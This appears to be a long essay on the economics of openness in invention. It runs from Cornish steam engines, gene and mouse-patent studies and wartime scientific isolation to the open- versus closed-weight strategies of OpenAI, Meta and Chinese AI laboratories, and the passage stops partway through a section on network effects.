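Hanson's prediction that AI projects would adopt common designs has come true to a degree hard to imagine in 2008. Similar networks now handle text, images and speech, and an improvement to one is often worth trying in the others. A 2023 review of the debate's predictions sided with Hanson on both shared knowledge and shared algorithms. Muon supports the verdict on algorithms, because it needed adjustment at each new size but nobody had to reinvent it.

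The first verdict drew objections. One commenter would have awarded the point to Yudkowsky because developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything, a waste that should surprise anyone who believed Hanson. The answer depends on the developer. Thousands of small developers fine-tune other people's models, as Hanson would expect. Frontier laboratories generally train each new large model from scratch, even when they own the old one, and carry over methods and data instead of weights. Yudkowsky had predicted that cheaper computing would make such relearning more common.

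The sharpest exchange was about merging models. The reviewer had argued that the internal representations of two fine-tuned image generators are largely compatible, since people can combine the models by averaging their weights. A critic replied that this worked only for image generators and that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed close to impossible. Another commenter cited experiments in which averaging had also worked for language models and image classifiers. The critic then argued that the models in those experiments shared a starting point and early training, which most pairs of large language models do not.

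The second commenter accepted this about averaging but not about sharing knowledge in general. People had already joined separately trained language and image models with extra connecting layers, and hobbyists trained their models on GPT-4's answers. Another participant suggested that few people joined two language models because most had learned from much the same text, so combining them would add little. FlexOlmo has since shown that models can pool knowledge from different private data, but only with the common starting point that the critic had in mind. Yudkowsky's apple example has held up well on the narrow question of copying thoughts directly between independently trained systems. The difficulty of such copying matters less than he expected because people can share methods, text and answers instead.

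Yudkowsky was also right that AI would learn from raw data and not from facts that people had entered by hand, as in Cyc. But language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of content, though wrong about its form. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without human games, as evidence that accumulated human knowledge was dispensable. Hanson thought this was weak evidence because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see the whole map, did start by learning from human games.

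The two men's disagreement over whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones is still the hardest to judge. The reviewer favoured Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements. A commenter replied that the Transformer was one simple idea and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in computing power and the engineering needed to use it. The speed-run provides some evidence for both views. For 21 months its records fell mostly by a few per cent at a time, as Hanson would expect, and then one person's idea brought a bigger improvement than all of those records combined. Brunborg published it, so the other contestants can now build on it.

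## What past technologies show about open and closed invention

Sharing helped the chess programmers and the NanoGPT contestants, but we can't tell how much, because we have no version of either history without sharing to compare. Older technologies offer some better comparisons because, in a few cases, access to an invention opened or closed suddenly for reasons that had little to do with the invention itself. Economists have measured what other people then did with those inventions.

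### Collective invention in Cleveland and Cornwall

In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen used the term "collective invention" for competing firms freely sharing how their equipment is designed and how well it works. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. Firms there spent little on research. But when one built a blast furnace to a new design and made iron more cheaply, it described the furnace at engineers' meetings, in journals and to visitors. The next firm to build then took the change a little further. Firms saved fuel by increasing the height of furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 and the temperature of the air they blew in from about 600°F to 1,400°F.

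*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes a second case, the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornwall's tin and copper mines. Coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so mine owners cared a lot about an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. James Watt's separate condenser, which he patented in 1769, eventually more than doubled the duty of the best earlier engines. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mines a third of their savings on coal and refused to license the condenser to local engineers who wanted to improve on it.

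The patent ran out in 1800, but the freedom to copy did not speed up progress by itself. For a decade, mine owners saved on royalties and neglected their engines. In 1811, a group of mine managers started Lean's Engine Reporter, a monthly publication that gave the design, operation and duty (fuel efficiency) of the pumping engines in Cornwall. At about the same time, the engineer Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine there and let anyone copy it. Its layout soon became standard.

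| Engine | Duty (millions of pounds) |
|---|---|
| Best engine before Watt, 1772 | 9.45 |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's established design | 26 |
| Cornish engines around 1821 | 28 on average, 47 for the best |
| Cornish engines by 1844 | over 50 on average, over 100 for the best |

The best steam engines of the 1840s did the same work as Watt's with about a quarter of the coal. William Pole, an engineer who wrote a treatise on them in 1844, found the changes so gradual that he could hardly say who had made each one.

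Nuvolari credits the acceleration to the publication of the reports, and the idle decade after 1800 supports this. But the Reporter and the high-pressure engine arrived almost together, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from sharing and how much from the new engine. The gains also came while copper mining was booming and mines were buying new engines. When mining declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, even though the Reporter continued until 1904.

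Engineers elsewhere could read about the Cornish results, but many did not believe them. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated. Most of Britain kept Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* treats this as a Cornish technological lead, which lasted for decades even though Cornwall published its methods. Expensive coal also gave Cornish mines a stronger reason to change.

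### Why sharing paid in Cornwall

Mines sold copper and tin, not engines, so a mine did not lose customers when its neighbour's engine improved. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained from anything that lowered costs across the district. Better engines also raised the value of the ore still in the ground, as better furnaces did for Cleveland's iron ore.

The engineers had a different motive for wanting results published. Mines hired them for one engine at a time, and a high figure in the Reporter advertised their skill to future employers. Investors could therefore cooperate by sharing results even though the engineers were competing for work.

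Pooling results also helped because no theory of the time could predict how a change in steam pressure would affect an engine with a boiler, valves, a beam and hundreds of feet of pumping gear. Engineers learned by changing a detail, running the engine day and night, and observing the result. One engineer could try only a few designs in a career, but anyone could read the results of dozens in the Reporter.

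Cornish engineers largely stopped patenting. Counting Arthur Woolf, a Cornishman who worked for a time in London, they held 9.4 per cent of British steam-engine patents up to 1812 but only 0.9 per cent of those from 1813 to 1852. Their customers also discouraged patenting. When Woolf offered mines his patented engine in return for a share of their fuel savings, most waited until the patent expired in 1818. He did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823. James Sims patented an engine in 1841 that ranked second in the Reporter, but other engineers and mine owners mostly avoided it.

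The arrangement was not easy to copy elsewhere. In 1855 steam users in Manchester founded an association on the Cornish model. Its reports identified firms by number instead of name, and only a small portion of steam users joined.

### Why an inventor can gain from being copied

Cornish investors did not mind being copied because they owned parts of one another's mines. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) argues that an inventor can gain from imitation even when the imitator competes for the same customers. For this to happen, innovation must be sequential, meaning each invention builds on the one before, as Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus 1-2-3 and Lotus built on VisiCalc. It must also be complementary, meaning firms try different approaches, and two are more likely than one to find the next step.

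A simplified version of the model leaves out the cost of research. A firm working alone has a probability p₁ of making the next invention, which is worth v. With two firms, the probability that at least one succeeds is p₂. If one does, the other copies the invention at once and each earns v/2. If there is only one invention to make, the first firm does better alone, because it can expect p₁v instead of p₂v/2, and p₂ is never more than twice p₁.

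Now suppose that each success opens the way to another invention of the same value, and that the sequence ends at the first failure. Let W be what the firm expects to earn from the whole sequence. Alone, it has

W = p₁(v + W), so W = p₁v ÷ (1 − p₁).

With an imitator, it has

W = p₂(v/2 + W), so W = p₂v ÷ 2(1 − p₂).

The second amount is larger whenever p₂ is greater than 2p₁ ÷ (1 + p₁), the condition Bessen and Maskin give. If each firm has an 80 per cent chance of success and their chances are independent, p₂ is 96 per cent. The lone firm can then expect four inventions before the sequence ends, and the two firms together can expect 24. Half the value of those 24 inventions is three times the value of the lone firm's four.

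The result depends on how much the two approaches differ and how fiercely the firms compete. If both firms try the same thing, p₂ is also 80 per cent, and the first firm earns half what it would alone. The first firm is also better off without an imitator if competition leaves each firm with less than a sixth of an invention's value, instead of half.

In the full model, research can be costly, and each firm is tempted to let the other pay for it and then copy the result. Without patents, firms may therefore do too little research, although this is less likely than with a single invention. A patent prevents copying but lets its owner block the next step. The owner could license the rival and take a share of the proceeds, but it does not know what the rival's research will cost. If it expects the cost to be low, it sets a high fee, and a rival with high costs gives up. This can happen again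 at every later step.

Bessen and Maskin conclude that society does better without patents if high research costs are rare and very valuable inventions are common enough. If research costs are usually high, society does better with patents. They cite an earlier finding about the American software industry. After courts greatly strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, the firms that acquired most of the new patents reduced their research spending relative to sales. That fits their model, but other changes in the industry could have had the same effect.

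The model also assumes that copying takes some special skill or equipment, because if everyone could copy an invention instantly, the inventor would earn nothing. Its case for openness applies mainly before any firm is ahead. A firm that already holds a patent prefers to keep it, even when this lowers the total profit the two firms could make.

### Celera's genes

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996, its laboratories had to post what they read on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company formed in 1998, published its own draft of the genome in 2001 but attached conditions to the data. Academics could use it for free in non-commercial research if they agreed not to pass it on. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for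 access, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had read by 2001 with other genes. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each other gene first read in 2001. Companies and hospitals used 3 per cent of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests and 5.4 per cent of the others. These differences exaggerate the effect of Celera's conditions, because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the reduction in papers and tests was 20 to 30 per cent.

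Williams then followed the same genes over time and found that research on a Celera gene increased in the first year after the public project released it and stayed at the higher level. In a third test, Williams compared 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but knowledge about the second group stayed roughly a year behind, apparently because of the extra year of restrictions.

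The loss to genetics as a whole could be smaller than the 20 to 30 per cent found by comparing genes. A scientist who avoids a restricted gene may work on a free one instead, which lowers one count and raises the other.

### Engineered mice

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2009), Murray, Aghion and colleagues studied a change in the opposite direction. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and imposed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use them. DuPont dropped most of these conditions under agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999. Researchers could then get a mouse with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

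Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. Murray and colleagues therefore counted citations to the papers behind 2,171 kinds of mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these, and the rest served as a comparison. After the agreements, citations to papers on the covered mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the others. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after a short adjustment period and 43 per cent later. It was 47 per cent for the Cre-lox mice and 27 per cent for the Onco mice. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get, but the study included only 28 kinds of them.

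Most of the extra work came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38 per cent. The 13 per cent rise among those who had cited it was too small to distinguish from chance. Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, gives a more cautious estimate that allows for the possibility that interest in the covered mice was already following a different trend. Under this estimate, citations rose by about 15 per cent at first, and the gap widened by about 5 per cent a year.

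Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) reported in the final version of the study that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice, though it could have discouraged creators by giving them less control over the mice. But many of the creators were academics, who gain from being cited, so the result is weaker evidence about companies that depend on selling what they invent.

### Science divided by war

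From 1914, the First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary, and after the war the Allies organised a boycott that kept them apart. Journals arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After the First World War began, scientists' citations of recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of work from their own country. Citations of the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists seem to have been unaware of the new work, not just unwilling to cite it.

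The researchers then compared scientists in different fields within the same country. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. War work does not seem to explain this, because the results held when the researchers left out chemists, the group most involved in making weapons.

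Scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The most productive scientists also lost far more than the rest. A switch between topics is a less likely explanation here than in the gene and mouse studies, because this study measured what each scientist produced rather than how often scientists chose a particular gene or mouse.

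This case is the closest of these to full isolation, because each side stopped both sharing with the other and receiving from it. But each side was still a large community with many laboratories, so a single AI project that cut itself off would lose access to a far greater share of its field.

Governments have also imposed secrecy on individual inventions. During the Second World War, the US patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, many of them in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. The inventors could not disclose their work or apply for patents abroad, and the government lifted most of the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders held back follow-on invention and made it harder to bring products to market. Inventors also moved away from the fields with the most orders, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. The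 orders did keep the technology out of public view, as intended. They are a better guide to the effects of hiding a training method than patent disputes are, because other inventors could not find out what had been invented.

### Why gene patents had no measurable effect

Not every restriction slows later work. Heidi Williams, who wrote the Celera study, later examined patents on human genes with Bhaven Sampat. They compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in refused ones. They also used the fact that some examiners are stricter than others, so similar applications can succeed or fail largely by luck. With both methods, they found no measurable effect of a patent on later research or product development.

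Both results can hold because a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patent applicant has to describe the invention, and anyone can read the description without signing an agreement. A scientist could therefore learn the same things about a gene whether its patent succeeded or failed. Celera made people accept its conditions before they could see the data and barred them from passing it on. DuPont's terms made it hard to get the mice. Follow-on work suffered much more when researchers had trouble getting the material itself than when somebody merely held a legal claim to it.

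If the existence of gene patents made companies wary of genetics in general, research would have fallen on both groups of genes, and the patent study's comparison of the two groups would not reveal the drop.

Watt's patent did more harm than the gene patents because it covered the basic design of the engine. Boulton and Watt enforced it in court, and even engineers who understood the condenser could not build on it. In AI, a licence that lets people download a model but limits how they sell it is more like a gene patent, unless the model's owner enforces it as Boulton and Watt did. Unpublished weights and training recipes are closer to the wartime secrets.

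### A fast closed project

Celera is also the strongest example here in favor of closed development. Its founders planned to sequence the whole genome within three years, and it published a draft 33 months after it was formed. The public project had started eight years earlier and originally aimed to finish in 2005, but after Celera appeared, it moved its target to 2003 and promised an early draft. Many observers thought Celera's entry was the reason. Williams notes that if Celera sped up the whole effort, the benefit might outweigh the later harm from its restrictions.

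Celera, however, kept its own data private while using its competitor's, which the public laboratories posted every day. In its 2001 paper, Celera reported that its own readings covered the genome about 5.1 times over, and that it added public data covering it another 2.9 times. More than a third of the data in its draft therefore came from the competitor. Celera also kept little of its lead. The two projects published their drafts in the same month, and only about 6 per cent of known genes were ever available from Celera alone, for two years at most. Celera stopped reading the genome after publishing its draft, much as DeepMind stopped improving AlphaZero, so neither case shows how long a determined leader could stay ahead.

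### How far the results carry over to AI

AI researchers, like Cornish mine engineers, have to test changes because theory gives them little help in predicting the effects, in their case on a large model. Pooled results ought to be as valuable to them as they were to the engineers. But unlike the mines, which did not compete on their engines, AI companies would be helping their rivals improve the product they sell.

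Access to computing power is the other large difference. In genetics, a scientist with an ordinary laboratory could start work soon after a gene or a mouse became freely available, and newcomers produced most of the gain. In AI, newcomers can fine-tune a published model or test an idea on a small one, but few have the chips to work at the largest scale, even when the methods are published.

Sharing can still help laboratories choose better experiments. Suppose ten laboratories each have enough chips for 100 large experiments a year, and 30 of each laboratory's experiments repeat something another has already tried. Together they learn 700 new things. If they publish everything, including failures, they can replace the 300 repeats with new experiments and learn 43 per cent more with the same chips. If only 5 in 100 are repeats, the gain is about 5 per cent. Nobody outside the laboratories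 knows the real proportion, because failed experiments are among the results laboratories are least likely to publish.

The limit on chips also affects who benefits from published research. In the First World War study, the scientists who could do the most with the best research lost the most when they could no longer get it. In AI, the projects that can do the most with a new training method are those with the most computing power, mainly the leading closed companies. A published improvement may therefore speed up these companies, which publish little in return, more than it helps small laboratories like the ones that openness let into genetics.

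## Who pays for improvements that rivals can copy

A laboratory that publishes an improvement pays the full cost of the research, while its best-equipped rivals may gain the most from it. The main economic objection to sharing is that it will lead fewer laboratories to pay for research. Bostrom traces this objection to the economists Joseph Schumpeter, in 1942, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962. An existing idea does the most good if everyone can use it immediately, but a firm has less reason to look for new ideas if it cannot profit from being the only one to have them.

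Suppose a training method costs $60 million to find and would save each of ten equal laboratories $20 million, or $200 million in all. If the others could copy it at once, the laboratory that paid for the research would recover only $20 million, so it would not do the research. It might recover even less, because ten laboratories with the same lower costs are likely to cut their prices. If it could keep the method secret and win customers worth another $50 million in profit, it would gain $70 million and do the research. The other nine laboratories would then go without the method, but without secrecy nobody would have it.

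### Why firms share anyway

A firm can profit from an idea that others can copy if it owns something the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that works out how to reach ore it could not extract before. Other companies may copy the technique, but the inventor still has its own ore, as the Cornish mine owners did. A software firm can give away a program and sell support for it. In AI, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud service.

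Selling a model as a service raises less money for research if rivals can sell the same service. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes companies such as Groq and Together AI that specialise in running other developers' open models. These companies compete on speed and price, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing and leaves little to pay for research.

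Publishing also helps laboratories recruit. Researchers like to show their skill to peers and future employers, and Bostrom thought this mattered most to the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from a reputation. Recruitment is a better reason to publish papers than to release trained models. The recruiting advantage of openness is also limited, since many of the researchers who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic, whose models are closed.

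Firms also do research so that they can understand and use what others discover, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Moonshot, for example, could use Muon in a huge model only because its engineers knew how to modify it. A firm would therefore pay for some research even if it had to publish everything it found, but the need for absorptive capacity gives it no reason to publish voluntarily.

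A laboratory can benefit from paying for improvements that rivals can copy if its design becomes a standard, because what others build on that design is more likely to fit the laboratory's own system. Google's control of the Android operating system gives it influence over the mobile phone industry, and Meta hoped for similar influence when it released its Llama models, according to NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*.

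Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate the value of these benefits from data on Hugging Face models. In their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the difference to what a developer learns when others adapt its model, which helps it build a better one next time. However, they infer this from developers' choices, assuming that each chose the degree of openness that benefited it most. Some of what they attribute to learning could therefore reflect other motives, such as recruitment or political goodwill.

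### A general rule and one laboratory's choice

Bostrom first considered what would happen if developers made their existing research public. More people could use the best techniques, but he expected only a small effect because so much was already public in 2017. The effect would presumably be larger now that leading laboratories keep more of their methods secret.

Over a longer period, openness also affects how much new research firms do. A law or cultural norm that pushed all developers to share would reduce what they could earn from a discovery, but Bostrom pointed out that laboratories would also repeat less of one another's work. If the rule covered patents too, they would not have to negotiate with many patent owners before selling a product. He gave no general verdict because the net effect would depend on the circumstances and on what developers had to share.

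A single laboratory can choose to share more than is profitable without causing a general loss of incentives. Bostrom assumed that the laboratory would otherwise have spent the money it gives up on something with no effect on technology. The case for sharing is weaker if that money would have paid for the laboratory's next experiments.

Donating research can reduce the total amount of research done. Bostrom cites a 2003 model of economic growth by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some conditions, free innovations displace a disproportionate amount of paid research. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million a year on research, and a donor spends $150 million to develop a free alternative to their products. If two of the companies lose enough customers to stop doing research, total spending, including the donor's, falls from $1 billion to $950 million. Progress could still speed up if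 everyone can build on the donor's work and the two companies would have kept theirs secret.

Bostrom thought that, on balance, a donor would plausibly speed up progress more by funding open research, at least if the research was on theory or better processes rather than a product that competes directly with commercial ones. By this reasoning, there is a stronger case for publishing a training method such as Muon than for giving away a finished model. The method lowers every laboratory's costs, while the model may take customers from the companies that pay for the most research.

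### How compulsory openness can backfire

Xu and colleagues modeled how an established developer would respond to an openness rule. In the first period, the developer sells access to an AI model, and a customer adapts it into a product. The programming tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. In the second period, a rival developer offers the customer another model.

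The established developer moves first. It chooses a high or a low fee, *w*, and a degree of openness, η, which covers everything from documentation and tools to weights and licence terms. The customer then chooses how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model. The work costs it

cQ² ÷ (1 + η),

so openness makes adaptation cheaper. If the customer earns θ from each unit of use and pays the fee out of that, its most profitable amount of work is

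Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) ÷ 2c.

A lower fee and greater openness both lead it to do more.

In the second period, the customer can stay with the first developer or switch to the rival. What the first developer published also helps the customer adapt the rival's model, because the customer can reuse some of the same tools and tests. This divides the cost of switching by 1 + η. Experience with the first model divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where *k* measures how much each unit of earlier work helps. Both developers are fully open by then and charge the low fee, so the customer stays only if kQ is at least η.

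The established developer has three strategies worth considering. In "Harvest", it shares everything, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. In "Defend", it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee so that the customer does more work and gains enough experience to stay even when the developer shares more.

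The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, where θ is 5, c is 1, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and full openness is 1.5.

| Value of experience (*k*) | Developer's strategy | First fee | First openness | Customer's work, first period | Second supplier | Customer's work, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Rival | 14.1 |
| 0.2 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Established developer | 7.5 |
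| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Established developer | 13.6 |
| 0.26, with full openness compulsory | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Rival | 14.1 |

The last two rows show what Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap", in which requiring the developer to share everything reduces the total benefit to both developers, the customer and the people who use its product by about 3 per cent. Under this rule, the customer will leave even if the fee is low, because kQ reaches only 1.46 and η is 1.5. The developer therefore no longer has a reason to keep its fee low, and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer then does 42 per cent less adaptation in the first period and only 4 per cent more in the second.

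The trap occurs only under fairly special conditions. With these numbers, *k* must be between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the cases they consider. Between 0.192 and 0.257, the same rule increases the total benefit, and below 0.192 it changes nothing because the developer already shares everything. The trap can also disappear if experience with one model makes it easier to adapt another.

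Xu and colleagues also assume that the quality of the underlying AI models is fixed. They show how a rule could slow the adaptation of existing models, but not whether it would lead developers to do less research on new ones, which is Schumpeter's objection.

Qiu and colleagues modelled a related choice, in which a developer that shares gives up some revenue but gains reputation. A developer with a weak model benefits from opening it at least partly, because specialists can then improve it and make it worth more. As the model gets better, the developer can earn enough from subscriptions and licences without their help, so it prefers to close the model. Jamison and Yu cite a 2025 study by Habibi, which similarly found that the incentive to release a model may decline as its quality approaches that of the best models. If this is right, most shared models will come from developers that are behind.

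### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would encourage researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became its chief scientist, wrote in an early email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to share less as OpenAI came closer to building AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science.

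Sutskever's reason for closing was safety. He feared someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe AI that would improve very rapidly. Other people saw a commercial motive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that some observers noticed the secrecy began when the models became economically useful. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* dates the change to after Microsoft's $1 billion investment. The email is good evidence that recruitment was one reason for OpenAI's early openness, but it doesn't settle why OpenAI became closed, because safety and profit both favoured secrecy at about the same time.

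Meta has changed course more often.

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Weights for approved researchers and officials, until they leaked a week later |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights for small models that can run on a laptop |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, with limits on selling access |

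Meta at first tried to stop the leaked weights from spreading, but within months it made openness its policy. It had less to lose than competitors such as Microsoft and Google because, as NZ Herald explained in 2024, it had no large cloud business through which to sell AI to other companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that Apple's fees and rules had restricted what Meta could offer on iPhones. If open models became the standard, no other company could control access to AI in the same way.

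By 2025 Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion in a year on AI, and in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, distilled from Muse Spark. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness would also distinguish Meta from those companies and help it argue for government support.

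Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. TRT Haber noted in *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* that Meta released it only days after announcing a newer closed model. An editorial in The Indian Express pointed out that three Chinese open-weight models scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents do programming tasks.

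This fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction fairly well, since Meta gave away a model that was neither its own best nor the best available. But Meta's ambitions seem to have mattered as much as its models' quality. Meta kept Muse Spark closed while still trying to catch up with the leaders.

The licence for Muse Spark Open also addresses part of Schumpeter's objection. A business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This protects Meta's revenue by keeping large cloud companies from profiting freely from its research. Developers may still fine-tune the model or distil smaller ones from it, so others can learn from Meta's work.

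### Why Chinese laboratories release weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and one likely reason is that open weights make foreign customers easier to win. Nagle and Yue say that people may avoid some models because they are foreign. A company that won't send its data to a service in China can still run a Chinese model on its own computers or pay an American firm to run it. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists control over data among the attractions of open-weight models, along with low prices and the freedom to fine-tune them.

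Open weights also spread a developer's design. According to figures that Xu and colleagues cite, other people had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face by August 2026. Krikorian argues that China is using open models to spread its technology, on the theory that the most widely adopted technology will shape the future of AI. The Indian Express wrote that the country whose models developers prefer could influence technical standards. Both are outsiders' interpretations of what China wants, and a company may have simpler commercial reasons for releasing open models.

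A company can release its model's weights and still charge for using the model, because few customers have the hardware to run the largest models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports on a service that passes companies' requests to many developers' models. In July 2026 its customers heavily used Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, even though these cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. For a Chinese laboratory with few foreign customers, a small share of a large market may be worth more than full control of a model that hardly anyone abroad would buy.

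### Open models' share of the revenue

Krikorian's figures, that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4 per cent of the money, come from Mozilla. Mozilla's announcement repeats them, but the Open Source Initiative, citing the same Mozilla report, puts open models at 20 per cent of use, measured in tokens, and 4 per cent of revenue. According to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla used data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models.

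The lower figure matches Nagle and Yue's study of OpenRouter. MIT Sloan reports that closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of tokens and nearly 96 per cent of revenue there between May and September 2025, leaving about 20 and 4 per cent for open models. These shares fit the study's finding that closed models cost about six times as much per token, since (96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) is 6. If open models had a third of the tokens and 4 per cent of the revenue, closed models would cost about twelve times as much. Mozilla may therefore have combined figures from different periods or samples.

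Neither version describes all of the world's AI work. OpenRouter handles slightly under 1 per cent of the market for access to language models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to use open models. The data also leaves out chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own computers. Customers often pay a hosting company to run an open model, so the laboratory that trained it may receive much less than the 4 per cent revenue share suggests.

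More recently, open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's service grew from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 29 per cent in June, while their share of spending stayed below 4 per cent. In July they reached 36 per cent of tokens and 8.6 per cent of spending, and Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90 per cent of the growth in the spending share. Anthropic alone took 65 per cent of the spending. Vercel counts only four Chinese developers as open-weight and values every request at the developer's list price, so these figures are not directly comparable with OpenRouter's.

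Cutting prices further would probably not bring open developers much more money. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. If a developer cut its price by 10 per cent and gained that little use, its revenue would fall by more than 9 per cent. But the study compared different models, so it does not show what would happen if one developer changed its price.

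Open developers therefore have to fund much of their research from other income, such as Meta's advertising revenue, or from investors' money. Closed companies collect most of what customers pay for access to models, which gives them more to spend on developing new ones. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on standard tests. This would have cut closed developers' revenue by at least as much. Customers would gain immediately, but AI might then improve more slowly if closed companies cut their research and open developers, which often follow their lead, could not replace it.

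## Whether a widely used system improves faster

A popular AI product earns revenue, benefits from network effects, and lets its developer learn from how people use it. It also attracts complements, such as add-ons and tools that outsiders build for it.

These effects are easy to confuse because they all grow with the number of users. Suppose a programming assistant becomes popular. A new user finds colleagues who already know how to work with it, although the assistant is no better. Outsiders write extensions that connect it to more programs. Its developer notices which suggestions users delete and trains the next version to avoid them. Only this last effect improves the AI model itself, and it requires the developer to see how people use the product.

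Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled markets in which people pay more for a product if they expect many others to buy it. The benefit of having many other buyers can be indirect, as when a type of computer sells well and more people write software for it. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose making their products compatible with competitors', while firms with small networks tend to favour it because it lets their customers benefit from the larger network. An AI company that is behind therefore has a reason to support common standards, while the leader may not.

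### How an inferior design can win

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how early popularity can decide which technology survives. In his model, customers arrive one at a time, choose between technologies A and B, and keep what they choose. Each technology becomes more valuable to later customers as more people adopt it. Some customers prefer A and others B, and nobody knows in what order they will arrive.

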